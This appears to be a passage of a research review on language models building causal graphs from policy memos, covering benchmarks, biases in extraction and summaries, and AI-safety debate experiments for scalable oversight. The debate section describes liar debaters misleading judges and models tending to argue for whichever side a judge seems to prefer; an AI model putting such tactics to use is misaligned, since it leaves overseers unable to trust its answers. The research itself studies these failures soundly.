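Researchers in system dynamics, which studies feedback through diagrams and computer simulations, have tested their language-model tools more systematically than Meyer or Kameyama and colleagues tested theirs. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) built sd-ai, an open-source tool that uses a language model to turn text into a causal loop diagram. To keep the model from relying on prior knowledge, they wrote texts about invented things, using sentences of the form "The more X there are, the fewer Y there are."

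GPT-4.5 and o1 passed all 24 of these tests, while the average across the 11 models was about half. GPT-4o found every link but gave some the wrong sign in 14 tests. The error always occurred when the text described a positive link through a decrease, as in "less funding means fewer inspections", which GPT-4o marked with a minus. One such mistake reverses the sign of every path through the link.

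The tool's prompt stresses feedback because the models tended to draw long chains that never looped back. This makes sense for a system known to contain feedback, but for an argument that includes none, such as the one-sentence case for the minimum wage, it may lead the model to add a loop the author didn't intend.

Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, report results from a larger set of tests. Schoenberg works at isee systems, which makes modelling software. The table shows how many tests each of seven Google and Anthropic models passed.

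| Task | Tests | Passed, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn sentences about invented things into a diagram | 24 | 20 to 24 |
| Add links to an existing diagram | 8 | 5 to 8 |
| Draw the links experts consider essential in a real case | 3 | 0 to 1 |
| Follow instructions on content, size and number of loops | 18 | 12 to 16 |
| Explain the errors in a simulation | 7 | 5 to 7 |
| Correct the errors in a simulation | 7 | 0 to 3 |

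The models were good at turning explicit statements into links and poor at supplying the mechanisms behind a real situation. But three tests are too few to establish a rate, and the same models passed one or two out of three when they built simulations instead of diagrams. In the last two rows, Claude Opus 4.6 explained all seven errors but corrected only three, so Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest passing the written explanation to the tool that makes the repairs. On the full set of simulation tasks, the best model passed 29 of 46. All seven models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

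The test with real cases does not penalise extra links, because a situation can have many valid diagrams. A tool could therefore pass while adding a dozen links that the text doesn't support. Metcalf and Schoenberg list freedom from bias among their principles but had no test for it yet.

Extra links seem to be common. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) ran the 53 diagram tests on a wider range of models. When the instructions set a maximum size, commercial models added unwanted links in 33 percent of cases, and open models running on Leitch's own computer did so in 49 percent. The best open model, Kimi K2.5, passed 41 of the 53 tests but only one of the eight that involved adding to an existing diagram. An analyst who runs Kimi locally to keep a confidential memo off commercial servers might get a good first draft but lose correct links when using the model to revise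 it.

Ordinary prose is harder to turn into a model than sentences that follow a fixed template. In *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three textbook stories, each illustrating a standard feedback pattern. They compared a basic prompt with one that described the standard patterns and led GPT-4o through each step.

| Story's pattern | F1 for links, basic prompt | F1 for links, full guidance |
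|---|---|---|
| A quick fix that makes the problem worse | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Growth that runs into a limit | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Overuse of a shared resource | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The guidance helped most with the simplest story, in which a company borrows to cover a cash shortage and the interest payments then leave it with even less cash. However, the textbook story was built around a pattern that the prompt described. Someone writing a policy argument may have no such pattern in mind, and a model that has just read a list of patterns might fit the argument to the nearest one.

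The same story shows how much a node's name can affect a score. With one of the intermediate prompts, GPT-4o called a node "cash availability" where the textbook had a need for cash. Borrowing raises the first and lowers the second, so the signs of the links changed. GPT-4o got credit for only one of the four reference links, although its diagram had the right feedback loops and Botello and colleagues judged that it captured the story's logic.

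*Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models* proposes reversing the roles, so that experts draw the diagram and a language model helps review it. The model draws the same system many times, and the researchers compare these diagrams with the experts' version. If a factor appears in most of the model's diagrams but not in the experts', the experts may have overlooked it, or it may just be something people often write about. The experts' diagram stays unchanged until they decide which is the case.

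## Controlled tests of whether the model adds its own beliefs and framing

A language model that draws a graph from a memo can replace the author's view with its own by adding links that the memo doesn't contain, doubting the wrong links, or rewording or omitting what the author said. A score against a reference graph doesn't separate these errors from ordinary mistakes, and an added link that happens to be true may even raise the score. Some researchers have therefore controlled what the model reads, and others have asked the model about effects for which they already had published results.

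### Graphs drawn from empty posts

To test how much of GPT-5.5's hurricane graphs came from social media posts, Jeong and colleagues reran the task with web search disabled, using 677 posts about Irma and 799 about Harvey that an existing collection labels as uninformative. A model that relied only on the posts would have returned no links, but GPT-5.5 returned graphs with an F1 of 0.58 for Irma and 0.41 for Harvey, compared with 0.12 for random graphs.

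This F1 counts both nodes and links. The last column below shows F1 for links alone, calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Hurricane | Posts given to GPT-5.5 | Link precision | Link recall | F1, nodes and links | F1, links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irma | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Irma | Uninformative | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Harvey | Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
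| Harvey | Uninformative | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The Irma results are more worrying. The scores imply that the reference graph had about 12 links. GPT-5.5 drew about eight links from the ordinary posts, five of them correct, and three or four from the uninformative posts, all correct. Someone who checked only whether each link was true would have preferred the second graph, even though the posts gave no evidence for it.

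The prompt made guessing easier for GPT-5.5 by identifying the disaster and listing the variables the model could use. A list such as "heavy rain, flooding, power cuts" (an invented example) already suggests some causal links. The real list came from the same framework as the reference graph, so it also gave the model the right level of detail. The model could earn credit for naming a listed variable even if it got the link wrong. Guessing would be harder if the model had to choose its own variables. In the ReCITE benchmark, supplying the author's variables seemed to help models extract links, but some of the improvement may have come from easier guessing.

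Grok 4.3 declined to draw a graph for Harvey because the posts contained too little evidence, which Jeong and colleagues see as a sign of a stricter standard. But it drew one from the uninformative posts about Irma, with an F1 of 0.54, so users can't rely on it to decline when the evidence is insufficient.

An analyst could run the same test on a policy memo by giving the model only the title and a list of nodes. The links it returns are ones it might add to any memo on the subject. Some may also be in this memo, so the analyst would need to check them against the text. The test is worth repeating for each memo because GPT-5.5 guessed much better about one hurricane than the other.

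### Doubting the wrong links

A model needs some knowledge of the evidence on each causal link to find the weak point in an argument. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on findings from leading economics and finance journals. Its benchmark contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each finding has a cause, an effect, a description of the setting and one of four results: an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or a mixed effect. GPT-5 mini extracted the findings, and three other models checked them against the papers. Economics professors reviewed a sample and approved 87 percent of the findings in it that had passed this check.

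The tested models were given the cause, the effect and the setting, and had to predict the result. The best ones were right about 84 percent of the time. Across the benchmark's tasks, the average model was right for 78 percent of increases and 64 percent of decreases, but only 35 percent of mixed effects and 19 percent of null results. A model that rarely predicts a null result will tend to treat a link as real when the evidence for it is weak. Many studies of the minimum wage find little or no effect on employment, so an analyst using such a model could miss the dispute they are looking for.

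Predicting a study's result without its data is hard for people too. Three economists each answered ten such questions in economics and finance and did worse than the commercial models on the same questions. The models' greater problem may be that their answers seldom express uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and added "unknown" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for only 7 percent of the economics questions and 9 percent of the finance questions.

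Another EconCausal task resembles the step from "it worked there" to "it will work here." The models received a finding from one study and predicted the result of a comparable study in another setting. The two results differed in 124 of the 415 pairs, and on these pairs average accuracy was 56 percent without the other study's finding and 44 percent with it. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, so the models were mostly copying the relevant one. Similarly, a model that has just read about Tennessee's success with smaller classes might be too slow to doubt that they would work in California. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 81 percent of the differing pairs right, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4o, so this weakness may be shrinking.

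### When economists' politics point in different directions

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same findings to test whether the models' errors favour one side. For example, people who favour free markets often expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while people who favour government intervention often expect employment not to fall. The team asked four language models what each side would expect for every finding, without showing them the published result. The two sides' expectations differed for 1,056 findings, about 10 percent of the total. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these: the pro-intervention side's in 507 and the pro-market side's in 371.

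Of the 20 models tested on these findings, 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured the pro-intervention expectation.

| Models | Accuracy, pro-intervention result | Accuracy, pro-market result | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 |

The gaps amount to about one extra mistake for every 12 pro-market results with closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, and about one for every seven with open models, which anyone can download. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did better on pro-market results, by 0.9, 3.3 and 0.4 points respectively. The gap also varied by subject, from 20 points in healthcare to 1 point in trade.

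Lee and colleagues checked whether pro-market results were harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, then compared 352 findings from each side with the same mix of subjects and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. But GPT-5 mini had the correct answer in its input when it rated the difficulty, and it was one of the models with a gap. If it gave lower difficulty ratings to results it would have predicted, the ratings already contain some of the bias that the comparison was meant to isolate.

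The labels for each side's expectations also came from language models, so they may reflect a caricature of what each side's economists believe. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications, and one accepted 94 percent while the other accepted 98 percent. They saw each classification before judging it, which is a more lenient check than having them classify independently.

The accuracy gap probably overstates the bias. Published results matched the pro-intervention expectation 57.7 percent of the time. Someone who knew only that rate and guessed "pro-intervention" for a random 57.7 percent of the findings would have a gap of 15.4 points (57.7 − 42.3) without any bias beyond the published record. The direction of the errors is a better measure, because this guesser would make equally many in each direction. Pro-intervention errors outnumbered pro-market ones by 2.3 percent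 of all errors for closed models and 7.3 percent for open ones. So the models, especially the closed ones, seem to lean only a little further toward intervention than the literature does.

That lean still matters to an author arguing against the usual findings. A model that follows the literature may accept a weak claim that a programme works and question a sound claim that it backfires. The experiment didn't test this directly, since the models predicted results and didn't read arguments. It also predates the leading models of late 2026, and Lee and colleagues found that the newer models in their sample leaned less towards intervention.

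### The dispute over "causal parrots"

Researchers disagree about whether models reason about causes or only repeat causal statements from their training data. Zečević and colleagues gave the second view the name "causal parrots" in a 2023 paper. An analyst needs to know whether a model can follow an author whose causal claims are unusual.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often fail to reason from a premise that contradicts common knowledge. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal premise and asked a yes-or-no question that depended on it. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, such as that excessive rain causes flooding, accuracy was at least 90 percent. When the premise was new, such as that excessive rain makes a boy named Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his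 health, accuracy was between 60 and 75 percent. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, such as that excessive rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance level. The models may partly have misunderstood whether the question was about the real world or the imagined one. Yamin and colleagues also suspect that training models to be factually accurate makes them less willing to accept false premises.

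Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, got a more favourable result. They described two independent causes of one effect to more than 20 models, asked how likely each event was given the others, and compared the answers with those of 48 students. Most models followed the stated causal rules more closely than the students did, even when random strings of letters replaced the variable names so that the models could rely little on memorised training data. Irrelevant text in the prompt made the models less consistent, though reasoning step by step helped.

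The two results are compatible, because meaningless names can't contradict anything a model already believes. Models can apparently apply a causal rule when they have no prior beliefs about it, but have more trouble when they do. These beliefs don't seem to come from remembering particular papers. EconCausal reports that closed models identified the paper behind a finding about 23 percent of the time and open models less than 1 percent, and that recognising the paper wasn't reliably linked to predicting its result.

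Following the rules closely also has a drawback. The students allowed more for unmentioned causes, which Dettki and colleagues treat as a difference in reasoning strategy because the task had no single correct answer. A model that takes the stated causes as sufficient is well suited to reporting an argument, but less suited to noticing that the argument omits job losses.

### Changes in tone, slant and coverage

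A summary can keep every causal claim and still favour one side through its wording. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) tested how four older models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed 21.9 percent of the time on average. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions, and hardly any were between positive and negative. Alessa and colleagues call this a change of framing, but the labels measure only tone, so a summary could replace "the policy destroys jobs" with "the policy destroys profits" and keep the same label.

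Studies of political slant have produced conflicting results. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles already labelled left-wing, centrist or right-wing. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. When the models were told to be faithful to the article, the summary's label matched the article's only 38 to 44 percent of the time, and most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centrist.

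Much of this drift may come from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which also chose "centre" too often when it labelled whole articles in another part of the study. Its kappa of 0.205 there implies that it agreed with the articles' existing labels about 47 percent of the time. If so, summarising lowered the agreement by 3 to 9 percentage points, and the rest of the mismatch was already present when the judge labelled the original articles.

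Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found a drift away from the centre. They had 13 open models combine several articles about the same event into one summary. With equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, a fair summary would have drawn a third of its content from each group. A small classifier labelled only 4 to 22 percent of the content as centrist and, for every model, more than a third as right-leaning. But they compared these labels with the outlets' known leanings, not with the classifier's labels for the source articles, so a classifier that rarely labels text as centrist would give the same result even if the summaries were balanced. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

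Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured coverage instead of political labels. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then listed what each summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared this with the original speech. This method separates the error of leaving out what someone said from the error of attributing to them something they didn't say.

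Ordinary similarity scores are poor at detecting misattribution. When Cunningham and colleagues swapped two speakers' opinions in a toy debate about office spending, the score fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, still above the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase. When they compared the texts speaker by speaker, the swap lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.50. The same problem arises whenever a policy memo reports an opponent's view. The graph should record "Critics say that employers will cut jobs" as the critics' claim, but a summary that omits "Critics say that" attributes the claim to the memo's author.

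In the real debates, the summaries treated parties differently mainly in what they left out. They covered left-of-centre speakers more fully, most clearly in the two Claude models, but did not misrepresent the other parties much more often. The comparison controlled for when people spoke, but apparently not for their language or the length of their speeches, so party may not explain the whole gap. Speaking order affected coverage more strongly than language did. Most models gave less coverage to the middle of a debate, and two small ones often left out the speakers there entirely. A model summarising a memo could likewise drop qualifications that appear in the middle.

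The studies that report a slant measured different things, which goes a long way towards explaining why they disagree about its direction.

| Study | What it measured | What it compared the output with | Apparent slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | Political label of the whole summary | The source article's label | Towards the centre |
| Huang and colleagues | Political mix of the summary's content | An equal mix of outlets | Away from the centre, mostly to the right |
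| Cunningham and colleagues | How much of each speech the summary kept | The speech itself | Towards left-of-centre speakers |
| Lee and colleagues | Predicted economic effects | Published results | Towards pro-intervention results |

A summary could be labeled centrist and still leave out more of what right-wing speakers said. The comparison with the speech itself is the most useful for someone checking a causal graph, because it shows whose claims are missing without anyone having to decide what counts as left or right.

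### What each safeguard would catch

Asking the model to be fair is the easiest safeguard, but it does little. In the parliamentary debates, an instruction to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on how much the middle speakers were neglected. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt meant to reduce bias and found that their effects varied by model. The resulting summaries also mentioned fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

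**Requiring a verbatim quote for every link** would expose links like those GPT-5.5 drew from uninformative posts, because the model would have had nothing relevant to quote. It would not reveal what the model left out. Software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the memo, but a person still has to decide whether they state the link. For example, "employment fell after the increase" describes a sequence of events without saying that one caused the other. In EconCausal, each extracted finding came with supporting passages, yet the economists rejected about one in six before the final filter. Some may have been rejected because they were not among the paper's main claims.

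Marking inferred links separately keeps them in the graph, where an added link may be the most useful one. The link from pay to jobs, for example, is worth showing to a reader of the minimum-wage argument, as long as nobody attributes it to the author. But a model that confuses its own beliefs with the text will also label the link as stated. It would be safer for software to mark every link without a valid quote as inferred, regardless of the model's label.

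Blank-input tests show where the model's prior knowledge is strongest, and so which quotes to read most carefully. They don't show whether the model would detect when an author's claim contradicts that knowledge. To test this, an analyst could reverse one claim in a copy of the memo, so that a higher minimum wage increases employment, and check whether the arrow's sign changes. If it stays negative, the model probably isn't relying much on that sentence. Results from Yamin and colleagues suggest testing claims that contradict common knowledge.

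Using several models removes errors that only one of them makes, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. Repeated runs of a single model had the same problem in the study of economics papers. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 come from different companies, yet each was 9 to 10 points more accurate on pro-intervention results, so their agreement about a contested link would be weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is more informative, particularly if the panel includes a model with a different lean, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

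**Rival graphs of the same text** are the best protection against choices that can't be settled by quoting the text, such as whether "earnings" means hourly or annual pay. But a single model may not present both sides equally well. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for deliberately slanted summaries, the judge recognised 89 percent of GPT-5's left-wing versions but only 61 percent of its right-wing ones. If the same happened with graphs, one side of the argument would look weaker than it is. Two graphs from one model can also both omit the same paragraph.

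To find omissions, an analyst has to start from the memo. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the models' neglect of the middle speakers by having them extract each speech's issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately before combining them, although the differences between parties remained. An analyst could have a model extract the links from each section of a memo in the same way before it draws the full graph. The analyst could also adapt their method of scoring summaries by asking someone who hasn't read the memo to infer each section's argument from the graph alone, then comparing the answers with the text. This takes longer than checking quotes, but it can reveal a missing qualification or a claim that the author had denied.

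## Debate experiments as a test of contested links

Another way to look for the weak link in an argument is to have one model defend the argument and a second model attack it. AI safety researchers have studied such debates since 2018, nearly always with questions that have a known answer, and they measure how often a judge picks that answer after the debate. Judges usually pick it more often after a debate than after listening to a single advocate. Debate helps much less when the judge can read the same material as the debaters, as someone analysing a policy memo normally can.

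### How a debate is supposed to find the flaw

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

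Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears no arguments about beaches or the weather. Irving and colleagues argue that one line of objection and reply is enough if both debaters are strong, because each will pick the point that most damages the other's case. A debate about the ten-link minimum-wage graph should therefore end up focusing on the link the attacker considers weakest.

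Using debate to test a contested causal link depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper reports a simple test in which the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One program argued for the correct digit and another for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent with pixels the debaters chose. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge was right only 74.4 percent of the time. A written causal graph imposes a similar commitment. Without one, someone who is losing an argument about annual earnings can switch to hourly pay.

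### When the judge lacks the text

Most later experiments compare debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, researchers assign a single model an answer to argue for. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask the model questions.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after consultancy and 60 percent without help. For language models as judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 percent. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive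 consultants made them less accurate.

Some of that benefit came from letting judges see parts of the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran nine tasks with known answers, using only AI judges. When the researchers withheld a text, most judges did better with a debate than with no help, but all of them did best when they could read the text. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was withheld, debate again beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. An analyst who has the memo is closer to this second case.

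Consultancy is also a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because it makes the model defend a wrong answer half the time, which nobody would do when asking it to analyse a memo. They therefore also let the consultant argue for the answer it believed, and found that judges trusted it about equally whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges caught the wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more of the right ones. This comparison is better evidence that an attacker can expose errors in a single analysis.

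### Judges who already have a view

Most people who follow a minimum-wage debate already have an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They used 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim, citing sources, and the judges could question both.

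*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the participants in each group began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of a narrower question on the same topic. The table shows how often human judges were right in these two experiments and in the one with hidden stories.

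| Experiment | Before or without debate | After debate | Before or without consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the Covid-19 experiment, debate mainly protected people from bad advice. When a consultant argued against someone's correct answer, that person gave it up about half the time. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions and 8.6 percent of debates. Sceptics improved as much from debate as everyone else, but they also improved a little with consultancy, and the difference between their two gains could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

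The result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50 percent, and the debate group started well below that. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3 percent. Having the judges discuss the debate did not help.

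AI judges gave less consistent results. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which might be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, which fits Gemma's result. Rahman and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o as the judge. When they gave it the demographic details and Covid-19 beliefs of their human participants, it was right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, more often than the participants were. An analyst who wants a model to judge a debate should first test it on questions with known answers, because it might be more accurate without the debate.

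### One critique or a whole debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the experiment most like checking an analysis. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check every solution automatically.

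Adding the critic improved the judge's F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The improvement came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic clearly helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. In one pairing where the critic didn't clearly help, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

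The critic's first statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal changed little. For a policy memo, it may therefore be enough to ask a second model for one criticism of each link and check those criticisms against the evidence, which would take much less work than a full debate. A list of critical questions might serve the same purpose.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could also reveal a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, but they did not test this. A direct test would use memos with a known flaw, such as a support factor known to be absent, and compare how often an ordinary analysis, a single critique and a full debate found the flaw. The judge experiments described here measured whether judges chose the right answer, so they can't show whether anyone found the faulty step.

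### Systems built to win policy debates

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) explain in *An autonomous debating system* that the system collected arguments from about 400 million newspaper articles and combined them with material people had written for common types of debate. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in public and argued for subsidising preschool.

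The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes won. Since 79 percent already supported subsidies and 13 percent opposed them, the system could win over at most 21 percent of the audience, while Natarajan could win over 87 percent. A 2021 research summary from Nature Asia said that the system had yet to win a debate. But Slonim says in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that in almost all its debates with people, audiences gave it the higher score for adding to their knowledge. That score is more useful for stress-testing an argument than the vote, which measured persuasion.

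In a separate evaluation, paid raters read speeches on 78 topics. For 50 of the topics, they agreed on average that the system had performed decently. They did not assess whether the policies would work. In its speech on whether to stop subsidising athletes, the system made several arguments about athletes' health problems and only partly addressed the subsidy. A causal graph of that speech would have links from sport to injury but might have no links from the subsidy.

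*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which takes part in American competitive policy debate. The format resembles a causal graph, because a team that claims a plan will do harm has to describe the present situation, the change the plan would cause, the steps that follow and the final damage, and support each with a published quotation. A team opposing a minimum wage increase might argue that employment is steady now, that the increase would raise labour costs, that employers would then cut hours, and that families would fall into poverty. DeepDebater uses groups of language-model agents to draft and criticise each part, drawing on more than three million pieces of evidence from past tournaments.

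Five experienced coaches rated three of the system's arguments above three written by people for overall quality, factual accuracy (an average of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.98) and faithful summary of quotations. The system then won 85 percent of 20 simulated rounds against cases that people had written, with Google's Gemini as the judge. It would have won 80 percent with Claude as the judge.

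The win rates again measure how persuasive the arguments were, this time to a language model. The factual ratings come closer to measuring whether the system was right, but they cover individual claims, not whether the plan would have its promised effect. A team could quote the Tennessee class-size trial accurately and still be wrong that its result would carry over to California.

### A debate about jobs

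To test the link from pay to jobs, an analyst needs a narrower proposition than "the minimum wage should be raised", which lets each side talk about whatever suits it. The proposition must also be one that would change the conclusion if true. In the invented example from the stress test, the increase no longer reduces poverty if about 21 percent of the affected workers lose their jobs. The debate could therefore be about whether job losses will exceed 21 percent.

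The defender might say that the loss will be close to 2 percent and cite studies that find little or no effect on employment. The attacker could answer with studies that find substantial reductions, including Neumark and Wohl's. The defender could then ask for a study that found losses as large as 21 percent. The judge can look up each claim. If the judge decides that the evidence supports a loss of at most 10 percent, the two sides still disagree about jobs, but the conclusion about poverty holds either way.

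A debate's set-up can favour one side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, and that the second speaker has a large advantage when the debaters take turns. Given a choice, models tended to defend the side the judge seemed to prefer. The analyst should therefore assign the sides, have both debaters write at the same time, and repeat the debate with the sides swapped.

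### Assumptions that both debaters share

Both debaters in this example accepted that 30 percent of the affected workers live in poor households. If the true share is 10 percent, poverty stops falling at a job loss of only 6.5 percent, and the judge's figure of 10 percent for job loss would reverse the conclusion. The attacker would gain by raising this but could miss it. When both debaters are copies of one model, they are likely to overlook the same things.

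The debaters may also share an assumption about what to measure, and could argue about the job-loss rate for hours without noticing it. With 2 percent job loss spread evenly, the example gives a net 6,790 households leaving poverty. If all 2,000 lost jobs instead belong to workers in poor households, 28,000 of the 30,000 poor households keep their jobs, and a quarter of those, or 7,000, leave poverty. No other household falls into it. By this count the policy does slightly better when the poor bear all the losses, because the count ignores how poor anyone is.

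Errors of this kind are common when models discuss a question to reach a joint answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions by hand and found that in 65 of them the models had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, at least one model gave the right answer but the final decision was still wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared discussions among three models with a simple majority vote on their first answers. Discussion improved accuracy only a little, and it made the models agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often. Debaters defending opposite sides have less reason to conform, but they can still start from the same mistake.

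Using different models should help, though most of the evidence concerns judges. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs and had them deliberate in groups of seven. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In groups that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time.

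Models from different developers can make the same assumption. In one physics problem from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all counted the turns of an accelerating object in the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions, when the correct answer was 3,536. Such shared errors affected only 2 or 3 percent of the 198 questions. Agreement alone doesn't prove a shared error, because, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out, two accurate models will often agree because both are right. But the minimum wage debate has no answer key for distinguishing shared errors from correct agreement, and models from several companies lean the same way on economic questions.

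After the debate, the analyst can quickly mark every link and support factor in the graph that neither side disputed, then vary them in a stress test. This would catch the share of workers in poor households, but only if someone had included it in the graph.

### When nobody has the answer

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice between two immigration policies as an example of a question where misleading arguments might let a convincing lie defeat the correct answer. The same problem arises with the minimum wage. If a debate moves a judge's estimate of job losses from 2 percent to 10 percent, we can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or caused one.

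A debate that follows one line of argument also suits some kinds of evidence better than others. A single counterexample can show that a computer program is wrong, but the case for or against job losses rests on many imperfect studies. An attacker could truthfully expose a flaw in one study and leave the judge thinking the whole finding had been refuted. Irving and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, and that the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that the answer is unknown. In the jobs debate, that could mean rewarding a model for showing that the studies cannot distinguish between 2 and 10 percent.

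Sometimes a debater can tell that an argument is wrong without being able to find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Similarly, a critic may doubt the result of a large economic simulation without knowing which of its hundreds of assumptions is to blame. The paper proposes that the critic estimate how likely each step is to be true, instead of having to name the false one. The support for this method is still mathematical, and nobody seems to have tried it on policy arguments.

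Better evidence would not settle a dispute about values. At the best guess of 2 percent job loss, 7,350 households leave poverty and 560 fall into it, and two people who accept both numbers can disagree about whether that is a good trade. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) had models debate 50 political and social questions. The questions had no reference answers against which to measure accuracy, so the paper measured how much the models disagreed and whether they changed position.

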